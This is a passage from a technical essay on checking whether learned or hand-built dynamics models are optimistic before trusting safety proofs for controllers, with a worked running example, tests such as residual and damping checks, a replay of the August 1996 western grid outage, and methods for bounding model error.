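On the running plant it works quickly, exposing both the wrong drift and the missing motor limit in two one-step runs near the middle. With the motor off, the plant goes from x = 1 to 1.1 instead of the predicted 0.734, so a = 1.1. The old logs give a − 0.3b = 0.8, so b = 1. The next search picks k = 1. From x = 2 the refitted model predicts 0.2, but the plant goes to 1.2, because the controller commands a push of 2 and the motor delivers only 1.

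This depended on the searches returning controllers that revealed the faults. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) warns that a policy that doesn't excite the system enough leads to bad updates of the simulator. If the search had returned k = 0.3 again, the new data would have added nothing.

In the robot experiments described earlier, new failures from the policy's own runs improved a world model's ability to tell success from failure far less than altered versions of successful runs did. Refitting can also change the controller, so that recordings of the original no longer describe the one in use. Xu and colleagues also repaired a network that both predicts outcomes and chooses the robot's actions. After 5,000 training steps on replays of grasping tasks, its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and after 20,000 steps it was 26.

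Testing is most limited at the edge of the certified set. To check the claim that the running plant is safe when started at 12, the engineer would have to start it there, and no controller can bring it back from that state.

*Physical AI* cites a method that limits how much model error accumulates by generating only short imagined runs, each starting from a real recorded state. However, a short run can miss a slow failure, such as the running plant's 42-step drift from 10.1 past 15.

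### Penalties for unreliable predictions

Another remedy is to make the search avoid predictions that are probably wrong. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score how unreliable each short stretch of generated video is, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the policy's reward by 1 − αH, where H is the score and α sets the strength of the penalty. Average success on three suites of simulated tasks was 63.7%, against 60.9% for the best alternative and 48.7% before this training. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 of 40 to 32 of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

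The best α was 0.3 on two suites and 1 on the third. At 0.3, a predicted success rated completely unreliable keeps 70% of its reward, so the policy still gains more from it than from an accurately predicted failure. The unreliability score is also only a proxy, trained on four measures of image quality and consistency.

Stronger penalties reduce performance. If the engineer keeps the running plant within the recorded range, the proof covers only starting states up to 3, although the plant is safe up to 10.

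*When World Models Lie* (2026) corrects for model error during operation. It uses the prediction errors measured so far to adjust the estimated boundary of the unsafe set, so that a safety controller takes over earlier. With the model's natural errors, this method had the fewest failures of the methods compared, with a similar success rate. But it can respond only after it observes an error. On the running plant, the first step from 12 reveals an error of 2.6, and by then it is too late to recover.

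### Training the model and the controller together

Ordinary training optimizes the model for accuracy, but the controller needs something else, so some researchers train the model and controller toward a single goal. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) derives a score that never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true return, whatever the model. The score combines the logarithm of the reward with a penalty for events that are more likely in the model than on the plant.

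Suppose a grip holds half the time, for a reward of 3, and slips half the time, for a reward of 1, so the true average reward is 2. The model that maximises the score weights each outcome's true probability by its reward, so it predicts that the grip holds 75% of the time. Its average reward is then 2.5, which is too high. The penalty corrects this by multiplying each reward by the outcome's true probability divided by its predicted one (in logarithms, by adding the log of that ratio). The result is 3 × 0.5/0.75 = 2 for holding and 1 × 0.5/0.25 = 2 for slipping, so the average is again 2.

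The model is therefore optimistic by design, and only the penalty makes the score trustworthy. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the penalty with a classifier that distinguishes real transitions from predicted ones. If the classifier is imperfect, the guarantee can fail. In their larger robot-control tasks, they left the penalty out of the policy's reward because including it hurt performance. One resulting model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's gripper before any contact, and another overestimated a running robot's chance of staying upright after tripping. The method often learned good policies, but a safety proof that used such a model would understate the danger. In the grip example, it would put the chance of a slip at 25% instead of 50%.

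Training a model together with a certificate carries a similar risk. Chou and colleagues found that joint training could produce a valid certificate for inaccurate dynamics, so they fit the model first, then held it fixed while training the controller and the certificate.

### A check that took no part in the search

An engineer can also keep a second model out of the search and use it only for the final proof. If its errors are independent of the first model's, the margin it gives for the chosen controller is right on average, no matter how many controllers were tried in the search.

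Separate training data don't guarantee that independence. In the treatment example from Bastani and colleagues, a second line fitted to new data is the same as the first, so its prediction is too optimistic at the same end of the range. Two networks fitted to different halves of the running recordings would likewise both miss the motor's limit. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. Standard evaluation with a fitted model still showed employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers they reviewed on data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated the policy with a model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy.

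One recommended method evaluates a policy on recorded decisions that happen to match its own, which works without a model if the old decisions were random. Over a long machine run, however, matches are too rare. With ten equally likely inputs per step, a ten-step log matches a new controller about once in ten billion runs. A useful check model therefore needs a different source of information, such as the motor's data sheet or recordings over a wider range.

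The engineer also has to use the check only once. If a controller fails and the engineer resumes the search until one passes both models, the second model becomes part of the search. If the models' errors are independent and the true margin is −2s, an unsafe candidate passes both about once in 1,900 tries, so testing 1,000 such candidates gives about a 40% chance of a false certificate.

Test runs have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues saved 12 versions of the policy in each of 15 training runs and compared them over 750 simulated episodes. On the block-pushing task, the best version overall succeeded in 20.5% of episodes, while the best version from each run averaged 17.3%. They chose and scored the best version on the same episodes, so 20.5% is probably too high. Testing it on new episodes would give a fairer figure.

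## Tests that look for optimism

Once the engineer has chosen a controller, a reviewer can run tests that, unlike a held-out average, check directly for outward error. It makes sense to start with existing recordings, then run small experiments in the middle of the safe region, and attempt full runs only if the earlier tests have found nothing.

### Signed residuals near the edge

A residual is the recorded next state minus the model's prediction. The reviewer takes the records from a band just inside the edge of the certified set and keeps only the outward part of each residual, since only that part reduces the margin. The reviewer then calculates the average outward residual, the largest one, and the share of records whose outward residual exceeds the margin. The reviewer does this separately for each stretch of the edge, because the same error can point outward on one stretch and inward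 on another.

In the running example, there are no records between 10 and 12, so the reviewer has to ask for new measurements. Starting the plant at 12 would lose control of it, but the engineer can work outwards from the middle, running the controller for one step from each start. From 4, 5 and 6, the plant lands 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 further out than predicted. These errors lie on the line 0.3x − 1, while the margin at the edge of a set of size x is 0.2x. The two are equal at 10, so the engineer can find where the proof stops holding without starting the plant beyond 6.

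The estimate is rough if the plant is noisy. With noise of 0.1 and 25 repeats at each start, the crossing point has a standard error of about 0.7, so a cautious engineer would certify a set well inside 10. The method also assumes that the error grows smoothly. When a tyre loses grip or a finger touches a cup, the error can jump without warning, so tests near the edge need an independent way to recover the plant, such as a tether or a stronger backup motor.

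Sensor noise can make this test misleading, as it does with held-out readings. If the reviewer uses the sensor's readings to pick the records in the band, the true states are usually closer to the middle than the readings, and an optimistic model can look accurate or even pessimistic. Using a second sensor to pick the records avoids this.

If the records exist, the analysis takes little time. Conformance checking uses the same residuals to test whether recorded motions stay within a stated error of the model's predictions. But a one-step residual too small to notice can still compound into a large error.

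### Growth rates and damping

To catch errors that compound, the reviewer can let the plant run for several steps and compare how fast a departure grows or shrinks in the plant and in the model. In the earlier example, sensor noise with a typical error of 0.24 reduced the model's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.078. With the motor off and a start at x = 1, the plant and the model differ by only 0.02 after one step. After ten steps the plant is at 2.59 and the model at 2.13, a difference of about twice the sensor's typical error. If the engineer knows the start exactly and only the sensor is noisy, this one run gives more evidence than 450 one-step tests. The plant stays in the range where the motor can easily bring it back.

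Engineers measure the damping ratio of a plant that swings. At a damping ratio of 10%, each swing is about half the size of the one before, and at 1% it is 94% of the size. At zero the swings stay the same size, and at a negative ratio they grow. If a model has a ratio of 1% and the plant has a ratio of −1%, the model's swings die out while the plant's grow, but the two differ by only about 13% after one full swing, which might pass for a small error.

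The test is easy to run because a brief push is usually enough to start the motion, but its results apply only to the conditions and the size of motion that the engineer tried. Under its controller, the running plant shrinks small departures exactly as the model predicts, so observing them does not reveal the danger beyond 10.

### A sudden command

The engineer can measure delay by timing the machine's response to a sudden command while all its usual software is running. This method tends to overestimate the delay, which is the safe direction, because a response can be detected only once the reading rises clearly above the noise. If the delay varies, the proof should use the longest one. The test may take only a few minutes.

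Repeating the test with larger commands also exposes saturation. In the running example, the engineer can send −3.6, the controller's command at x = 12, while the plant is in the middle of the road. The model predicts a next state of −3.6, but the plant goes only to −1. This one step shows that the model omits the motor limit, without endangering the plant.

A test with a sudden command can still miss fast lags. In Skelton's example, the responses of the model and plant to a constant push differed by less than 2%, yet the plant became unstable above a feedback gain of about 204. A reviewer can look for such lags by closing the loop at a low gain and raising it in stages, with a small push at each stage. Skelton's plant would show damping ratios of 39%, 17% and 7% at gains of 50, 100 and 150, while the model predicts no oscillation at any gain. The drop in damping is clear well before the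 plant becomes unstable, so the engineer can stop the test before that point.

### Two actions from one starting state

The reviewer can also take one starting state and two actions, one that succeeds on the plant and one that fails, and check whether the model predicts both outcomes. This catches models whose predictions depend on the starting state but not on the action, as tended to be the case for the robot world models trained mostly on successes.

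Whether the test catches the model depends on which pair of action sequences it compares. From x = 9 on the running plant, the controller brings the plant back, but the plant never returns if the motor stays off. The model without a motor limit predicts both outcomes correctly, so it passes. It fails on a closer pair, in which the motor stays off for either one or two steps before the controller takes over. After one step off, the plant reaches 9.9 and then slowly returns. After two, it reaches 10.89 and never comes back. The model predicts a quick return in both cases.

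The test must use actions that have failed on the plant or in a trusted simulator, because actions that look certain to fail often succeed. This makes the test cost much more for a vehicle than for a robot arm that handles plastic cups. The reviewer should also count how often the model predicts failure for actions that succeed. Even if the model correctly predicts all of thirty verified failures, its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

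### Runs under the new controller

None of these tests runs the whole closed loop for as long as the machine will operate. To test that, the engineer has to run the new controller on the plant, with starting states and conditions like those of real use, and count the failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough runs that a plant failing at that rate would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

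0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An engineer who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995. At three minutes a run, including the reset, 3,000 runs take 150 hours. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, those runs also produce three failures on average, and each one may wreck a machine.

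The arithmetic holds only for the conditions that the engineer samples. In the running example, if the starts are spread evenly over the certified set, one in six lies beyond 10, and there is less than a 1% chance that 26 runs will all start within 10. If every start lies within 3, even a million runs will miss the region beyond 10.

The runs also have to be long enough. More than a third of the starts that lose control are between 10 and 10.74, and from these the plant is still within 15 after 20 steps. An engineer who checks whether the state is moving inwards or outwards at the end of each run will catch these too.

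Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, apply the zero-failure rule in simulation. They accept a neural controller only after it completes enough random scenarios without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that its failure rate is at most 1%. If the controller fails a scenario, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain and restart the count. They are right to restart, because the old controller's successes are little evidence about the new one, but each new attempt gives an unsafe controller another chance, of up to 1%, to pass.

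Counting failures can reveal differences between controllers that average reward misses. Four comparison controllers, trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart, had reached similar average rewards, but they then broke the safety limits in between 2.6% and 13.7% of scenarios.

A controller that passes in simulation can still fail later. Curcio and colleagues enlarge the set of starting states in stages and verify a controller at each stage. One first-stage controller passed but later failed to stabilise the cart-pole. Two first-stage quadrotor controllers also passed, but neither completed a course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. The final controllers passed over much larger sets and worked on real hardware, even in the wind of a powerful fan. The researchers suggest that the size of the verified set indicates readiness for deployment, but their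 evidence comes from two machines and a small number of hardware runs.

### Replaying an incident: August 1996

Recorded incidents let a reviewer test a model against real failures without causing new ones. The reviewer sets the model to the plant's state just before the incident, feeds in the recorded events and compares the model's output with what the plant did. The best-documented case involves a planning model of a power grid, which engineers had assembled from data supplied by individual utilities. That model wasn't learned, but its error was optimistic.

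On August 10, 1996, the grid serving western North America broke into four islands, cutting off 30,390 MW of load and affecting 7.49 million customers. *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the sequence. Large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River when a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, and voltages fell. About five minutes later, another line sagged into a tree, and faulty protection equipment began shutting down 13 generating units at the McNary power plant. Power began to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. About 75 seconds after the first McNary unit stopped, the lines to California disconnected and the grid broke apart.

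The damping ratio of the swings was near zero at first. Automatic controls then raised output at other dams, mostly further up the river. This put more stress on the lines, and the damping ratio fell to −2.66%, at which each swing is 18% larger than the last. Towards the end, a long direct-current line to the Los Angeles area also began to swing, and the ratio fell to −7.62%, at which each swing is 62% larger than the last.

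When the engineers simulated the same events on the standard planning model, the swings died out. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs put the model's damping at 8.1%, so each swing would be 40% smaller than the last. The model's voltages also did not decay as the real ones did, and its frequency dipped only 60% as far as the recorded frequency.

Planners had relied on such models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry. Hauer and Dagle (1999) argue in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* that the models' "optimism" had led planners to overestimate the safety factor for heavy imports from Canada. After the 1996 outages, the limit on the alternating-current lines to California fell from 4,800 to 3,200 MW, and the limit on the direct-current line fell from 3,100 to 2,000 MW, according to *Power System Model Validation*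 (2010), a white paper from NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards. Restoring the old limits required, among other things, a model that could reproduce the event.

### Correcting the 1996 model

Kosterev and colleagues wanted a model that reproduced the mechanism of the failure, so they judged it by four criteria:

- the frequency and damping of the north-south swing, and how both changed during the event
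- the direct-current line's change from constant power to swinging power
- the average course of voltages, line flows and grid frequency
- the timing of the swings on different lines relative to one another

They then made five changes:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line with a detailed one that included its four terminals and their controls.
2. They added the automatic controls that raised output at three large dams. Simulations of this kind usually leave them out.
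3. They removed the speed controls on large steam turbines. In the model, these turbines raised their output as soon as frequency fell, but real ones may take minutes to respond. The simulated frequency then matched the recording closely.
4. They represented the real voltage controls and limits of generators on the lower Columbia, which let the model reproduce the falling voltages.
5. They changed the loads, meaning the equipment that consumes the power.

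After the first four changes, the model still had more damping than the grid. The planning model had treated loads in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. On a hot Saturday, however, much of the load was air conditioners and irrigation pumps, whose motors respond differently when voltage changes. With a mixture of motors and other loads, the damping finally came close:

| Stage | Recorded damping | Corrected model |
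|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | near 0% | 0% |
| After the dams raised output | −2.66% | −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | −7.62% | −6.35% |

The corrected model was still slightly optimistic at the end, with swings that grew by 49% each time instead of 62%.

A good match doesn't show that the corrections are the right ones. Morison and colleagues also reproduced the growing swings, but without motor loads and with a much simpler model of the direct-current line. They concluded that the line's behaviour was not a fundamental cause, and that retuning stabilisers at three plants in Southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues replied that Morison's load model ignored what customers were running that day, and that a model fitted to one set of conditions may fail in others.

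Hauer and Dagle consider the role of the direct-current line an open question. They note that the recording equipment could delay one channel relative to another by up to half a second. At the frequency of these swings, that is a phase error of about 40 degrees, which weakens the evidence for the fourth criterion. They recommend calibrating a model against many disturbances, staged tests and the grid's ordinary small fluctuations, and rejecting physically unrealistic parameters even if they fit.

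Their damping measurements from that day also show how quickly a test result can go out of date. At 10:52, operators briefly connected a large braking resistor to the grid, and the resulting swings had a damping ratio of 8.4%. The planning model gave 8.1% for the afternoon's events, so the morning test would have offered no reason to doubt it. But damping was 3.7% after a line failed at 14:52, and 3.5% after the failure at 15:42. Grid engineers treated anything below 4% as dangerous. Hauer and Dagle estimate that better tools could have given operators about six minutes' warning.

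Replay is slow. According to NERC, engineers needed nearly a year to reconstruct the grid's condition before the event and another six months of modelling to match what followed.

### Grid models since 1996

Correcting a model by replaying one incident can leave faults that did not matter in that incident. In 2000, a second poorly damped swing let engineers adjust the share of motor load in the corrected load model to fit both events. But after some short circuits, stalled air conditioners keep the voltage low for more than two seconds, and NERC reports that simulations with this load model showed the voltage recovering instantly. A replay of a 2004 disturbance matched the grid's frequency and main power flows reasonably well, but the simulated generators at the Palo Verde nuclear plant gave nearly 50% more voltage support (reactive power) than the real ones.

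Solar, wind and battery plants have since added a source of error. They connect to the grid through inverters, whose software determines how the plant reacts to a disturbance. NERC (2025) analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. Models that the plants' owners had supplied for planning studies did not reflect how the plants behaved.

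NERC also ran a check that needs no disturbance. For 150 plants, it compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the model of the whole grid. The setting for whether a plant responds to frequency changes matched in 87% of cases, but the setting for how strongly it cuts output when frequency is too high matched in only 30%. These mismatches show which plants to test first, though not which way the model errs.

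Even this check depends on records that many owners lack. NERC extended a deadline because the data it had requested were still not readily available, according to its *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025). MRO, the reliability body for part of the central United States and Canada, says in *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* that the industry lacks models that accurately predict how these plants behave in disturbances.

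In February, the US energy regulator FERC (2026) approved a revised standard that requires planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour, including its dynamic response, at least every 24 months.

Direct measurement has improved too. In *Thirty Years after 1996*, Trudnowski (2026) describes how the main grid operator in the Pacific Northwest has measured damping on the live grid for over two decades, by sending probing signals through the direct-current line and switching in the braking resistor. He also warns that stabilisers, the generator controls that add damping, can hit their limits in large disturbances, when the grid needs them most. A small probing signal may therefore show damping that a large swing wouldn't receive.

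Replaying past incidents can't test a model on a kind of failure that hasn't happened before, such as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind because excessive voltage drove the cascade (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). ENTSO-E attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Before the blackout, operators damped oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. A test that measured only damping would have counted this as a success. Operators use simulations to plan for both oscillations and voltage problems, and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that these simulations depend on accurate models and timely reassessment.

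All these faults occurred in conventional models, whose equations engineers wrote by hand. A neural network trained on simulations from such a model would reproduce its errors, and one trained on grid recordings would have few examples of growing swings to learn from. A reviewer would need to test either network against recordings of real disturbances and check the damping it predicts as well as its average error.

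### Searching for the worst case

Random runs are inefficient for finding rare failures, so the reviewer can search for them by using each run's result to choose the next. These runs can be on the plant or in a simulator that the reviewer trusts more than the model.

Suppose a simulator of the running plant includes the motor's limit. An engineer claims that every start within 8 is safe, which is true at the rated limit of 1. The reviewer lets the limit vary between 0.8 and 1, as it might with a weak battery, and adds a steady push of up to 0.1 in either direction, as a slight slope would. Control now fails only in extreme combinations, such as a start at 8 with a weak battery and an outward slope. About one in 190 combinations fails, so 100 random runs have a 59% chance of missing every failure. A search that changes one quantity at a time, and keeps each change that moves the plant further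 outwards, finds a failure in a handful of runs.

The search can also target the model directly by looking for the state where the simulator's outward error exceeds the proof's margin by the most. In the original example, it would find x = 12.

However, a search that finds nothing doesn't provide the confidence levels in the table above, because its runs aren't a random sample. It also can't find a fault that the simulator shares with the model. If the simulator also left out the motor's limit, the search would never find the danger beyond 10. Simulators can have other optimistic errors, such as ground that is too soft. They can also produce failures that wouldn't happen on the plant, so the reviewer has to check each one against the physics or a small experiment.

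Testing in a simulator mainly takes computing time and the work of building the simulator. On the plant itself, a search is the most dangerous of these tests because it deliberately steers the plant towards failure. The engineer should run it there only with a tether or other means of rescue, and stop when the state starts moving outwards, before it reaches the unsafe region.

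## Bounding the error and running the proof again

Tests like those in the last section can show that a model is optimistic at some state. To make a proof hold for the plant, the engineer needs a bound on the model's error at every state the proof covers, including untested states. The engineer can then add the possible errors to the model and run the verifier again.

For the running plant, the second proof replaces the learned model's formula with

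next x = 1.1x + u + d, where |d| ≤ e(x, u).

Here e is the error bound, and at each step d takes whichever allowed value does the most harm. A reachable-set verifier widens its box by e at every step, and a barrier function has to meet its condition for the worst d. Under u = −0.3x, every state within c of the middle stays within c if

0.8c + e ≤ c,

where e is the bound at the edge of the set, as long as it is no larger further in.

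If the engineer takes the error bound from the logs, as Gupta and Hwang's recipe does, e is zero. The condition then holds for every c, so the false proof again passes for starts within 12, even though it now includes an error analysis.

Suppose the engineer instead reads the motor's limit of 1 off its data sheet. The model is wrong by whatever the controller requests beyond 1, so e is 0.3c − 1 at the edge. The condition becomes 0.1c ≤ 1, so the provable region shrinks from 12 to 10, the plant's true limit. Most bounds aren't this exact. If the data sheet gave only a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for the limit, the engineer would have to use 0.9, and the region would shrink to 9.

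The bound is more useful stated in terms of the input, because |u| − 1 for requests beyond 1 applies to any controller, while 0.3|x| − 1 applies only to u = −0.3x.

### What each source of a bound assumes

Each method below bounds the model's error in states without data, so it has to assume something about those states. The last column gives the starting states that the second proof would certify on the running plant.

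| Source of the bound | What it assumes | Starts certified |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in the logs | Errors are no larger elsewhere | Up to 15 (false) |
| Limit on slope, from physics | The error changes by at most 0.3 per unit of x | Up to 9 |
| Limit on slope, estimated from the logs | The steepest change is in the logs | Up to 15 (false) |
| Gaussian process, three standard deviations | The error looks like a random function of a chosen size and smoothness | Up to 15 (false) |
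| Spread of an ensemble | Networks disagree wherever they are wrong | Up to 15 (false) |
| Conformal calibration on logged runs | New runs resemble the logged ones | Up to 3, with a stated probability |
| Certified approximation of known equations | The equations are right | Up to 10 |

A limit on how fast the error can vary is called a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the motor's limit but knows that asking for one more unit of push increases the actual push by between 0 and 1 unit. The controller's request changes by 0.3 per unit of x, so the error can't change faster than that. The error is zero up to x = 3, where the data end, so it is at most 0.3(c − 3) at the edge. The proof then succeeds for c up to 9. That limit is the right answer for the worst motor that fits the logs, one that never delivers more than the largest recorded push of 0.9.

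The result depends heavily on the slope:

| Assumed slope limit | Largest certified set |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 |
| 0.27 | 11.6 |
| 0.30 (true) | 9 |
| 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 4.5 |

Setting the slope limit one sixth too low makes the proof certify every start up to the unsafe region, while setting it a third too high shrinks the provable set by a third. One step from each of x = 4 and x = 5 would refute the low value, 0.25, because the errors there are 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.3. Steps from within 3.3 could not refute it.

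A Gaussian process treats the unknown error as a random function and returns a mean and a standard deviation at every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance, up to a maximum that the engineer chooses or fits. Fitting this maximum to the running logs, where every error is zero, gives zero. If the engineer sets it to 1, three standard deviations allow an error of at most 3. The false proof still barely passes, because 0.8 × 15 + 3 = 15, although the real error at 15 is 3.5.

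An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Wang and colleagues set their error limits to a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation, a measure they call heuristic. The engineer chooses the multiple, and the guarantee holds only if the real errors stay inside the limits. The networks' predictions tend to diverge far from the training data, so the spread will rarely be exactly zero as in the table, but the networks can also share a mistake. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, the input's effect at any given state is proportional to the input, so no member can represent an effect that levels off as the input grows. Their method takes the input's limits as known, which deals with this problem only if the engineer knows them.

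Conformal calibration uses whole past runs and requires no assumption about the error's shape. The engineer records the largest gap between model and plant in each of, say, 19 runs. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee is sound, but it covers only runs like the recorded ones, not runs that start the example plant at 12 or use a new controller.

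### Two plants that the data can't tell apart

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that some assumption about unrecorded states is unavoidable. In the paper's setting, an engineer has a model, a finite number of recorded single steps from the plant, a limit on the sensor error, and a fixed sequence of inputs to check before a robot executes it. A certifier is a program that takes all this and either declines or returns a tube, a set of states for each step that should contain the plant's path.

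The proof constructs two plants that would have produced the same data. On the running example, take the inputs that the controller would apply to the model from a start at 12. No record lies near 12, and the planned path is there only once. Let φ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at x = 12 and falls to zero within 0.5 on either side, and define

plant A: next x = 1.1x + u + aφ(x)

plant B: next x = 1.1x + u − aφ(x).

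Both plants fit every record exactly, because φ is zero at every record. The certifier receives the same information about both, so a deterministic certifier must give the same answer for both. But from 12, plant A goes to 9.6 + a and plant B goes to 9.6 − a. A tube that contains both paths needs a half-width of at least a, and the data don't limit a. The certifier therefore has to decline or return an infinitely wide tube.

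Huang and colleagues' first theorem states this for any plant, provided that the planned path passes a combination of state and input with no record nearby and doesn't come back to it. They call the result a trilemma, because a certifier can have at most two of three properties:

- Its tube contains the path of every plant that fits the data.
- Its tube has a finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the model error away from the data.

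The second theorem covers an engineer who gives up the third property and assumes that the error is smooth and limited in size. The tube can now be finite, but it still can't be arbitrarily thin. If the assumption allows a bump of height a, the half-width at the end of the plan must be at least

ag − Ca²,

where g is the factor by which a one-step difference grows over the rest of the plan, and C accounts for curvature in the dynamics. For a straight-line plant C is zero. With inputs computed in advance, a difference in the running example grows by 1.1 per step. A bump of height 0.5 at the first of 20 steps thus forces a half-width of at least 0.5 × 1.1¹⁹, or about 3.1. Records closer to the planned path leave less room for a smooth bump, which lowers a.

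These theorems are worst-case results that include plants with an arbitrary spike at x = 12, which nobody would expect from a motor and a road. They apply only to deterministic certifiers that must be right for every plant. They don't cover conformal calibration, which is guaranteed to be right only for most runs from one distribution. The width that the second theorem forces can also be small. For a simulated vehicle, the largest value that Huang and colleagues could prove was about 0.04 metres. So the first theorem is the one that matters to a judge, and it means that the bound can't come from the logs alone.

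### More data and worse coverage

Huang and colleagues' own certifier, ForeReach, takes a Lipschitz bound as an input. It first compares every pair of recorded errors and issues no certificate if any pair differs by more than the bound and the sensor noise allow. Otherwise, it calculates the largest error at each step that is consistent with the bound and all the records, and uses it to propagate the tube. It issues a certificate only if the tube avoids the obstacles and stays in the region where the bound applies.

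They compared ForeReach with methods that take their bounds from data, using a simulated point mass with four state variables and a simulated vehicle with six. Some test plans followed a corridor with many records, while others, the unsupported plans, went through areas with none.

Global calibration fits one error limit to all the records and applies it everywhere. On the point mass, it certified every unsupported plan, but none of its tubes contained the plant's real path. Half of the certificates were false, and the other plans were safe for reasons unrelated to the tubes.

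On the vehicle, the tubes from global calibration contained the real path for 42% of unsupported plans with 25 records, but for only 4.5% with 400. The extra records all came from the corridor, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about the unsupported plans. Over the same range, the share of safe corridor plans that the method certified rose from 7% to 98%, so an engineer who checked only the corridor would have thought the method was improving.

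| Method | Unsupported paths contained, 25 records | Unsupported paths contained, 400 records | Safe corridor plans certified, 400 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global calibration | 42% | 4.5% | 98% |
| Separate calibration per region | 42% | 90% | 7% |
| Gaussian process, three standard deviations | 22% | 10% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz method | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ForeReach | 100% | 100% | 98% |

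The figures for ForeReach include only the plans for which it completed a tube. With 400 records, it declined 94.7% of the unsupported plans without completing a tube, because the tube left the region where its bound applied. It certified none of the rest.

The comparison gives ForeReach an advantage, because its slope limits came from the simulated plant's own formula, plus a 50% allowance, and an engineer with a real vehicle has no such formula. In a more realistic variant, the limits had to hold for every vehicle whose parameters lay within a stated range. ForeReach then certified 99% of the safe corridor plans for a range of ±5% and 87% for ±20%, with no false certificates on unsupported plans. It also needs a good model to start from. Making the vehicle model about 1.4% worse halved the share of safe corridor plans it certified, while the point mass tolerated 16.6%.

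A published conformal method for planning gave no usable certificate at any data size. It divides a 10% chance of failure over the plan's 12 steps, or 1 in 120 per step. By the counting argument above, that requires the equivalent of 119 comparable records, so the method's error limit was infinite with 100 records or fewer. With more records the limit was finite, but the method also adds to the failure probability to account for the difference between the recorded and planned states. The calculated total was around 30, and anything above 1 is meaningless. Huang and colleagues replaced several parts of the method, including its learned error estimates and its updates during operation, so this isn't a test of the full original.

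The position of the records mattered more than their number. For plans from a learned policy, ForeReach certified 69% of the safe plans with 50 records placed where the policy tends to go, the same share as with 400 records on a fixed grid. With 400 records placed where the policy tends to go, it certified 97%.

### An assumption to use, or a claim to test

One can defend a supplied error bound as ordinary engineering. A motor specialist can check a statement such as "one more unit of request changes the push by between 0 and 1 unit" against the design. Unlike many assumptions, it can also be refuted. Huang and colleagues compare six kinds of assumption by two criteria, whether recorded single steps could contradict the assumption and whether it would be enough for a proof if it were true. Only two meet both, the assumption that the error follows a straight-line formula and a weaker one,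 a Lipschitz bound. The criteria suit their own method, and an engineer with recordings of whole runs could test some of the other assumptions too. Still, in their experiments with learned plans, ForeReach issued no false certificate as long as its bound was valid.

The argument against bounding the error from records is that records can refute a bound but never confirm it. Huang and colleagues prove that for any finite set of records and any slope limit, some error function fits all the records and breaks the limit between them. They also built an example in which the error is flat at low speed, where all the records are, and rises steeply beyond a threshold, much like the running plant's error beyond x = 3.3. They gave ForeReach a slope limit 31.7 times too small, which passed the consistency test because no pair of records contradicted it. The resulting tube was too narrow, and ForeReach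 certified a plan that hit the obstacle.

When Huang and colleagues added sensor noise, ForeReach declined the same plan, but only because the noise allowance had widened the tube. The consistency test still passed. It began to reject the slope limit only after they halved the limit again, and then in 9 of 140 conditions. Three standard methods for estimating slopes from data all returned 0.000 on this example. One of them follows the estimator from Knuth and colleagues' planner, though Huang and colleagues tested it without the rest of that planner.

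I think both sides are right, but about different bounds, and the judge needs to know where the number came from. A slope limit from the motor's design is evidence about states that nobody recorded, but one estimated from the model's training logs is hardly evidence about them, and passing a consistency test adds little.

### Bounds from equations and simulators

Sometimes an engineer has trustworthy equations and wants a network only because it is easier to verify. The error bound can then be proved. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train a ReLU network on samples from the equations and pass it to a solver, which searches the whole region for a state where the network and the equations differ by more than a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training samples and repeat. If the solver proves that no such state exists, every trajectory of the equations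 is also a trajectory of the network plus errors within the limit, so a safety proof for the network with those errors also applies to the equations.

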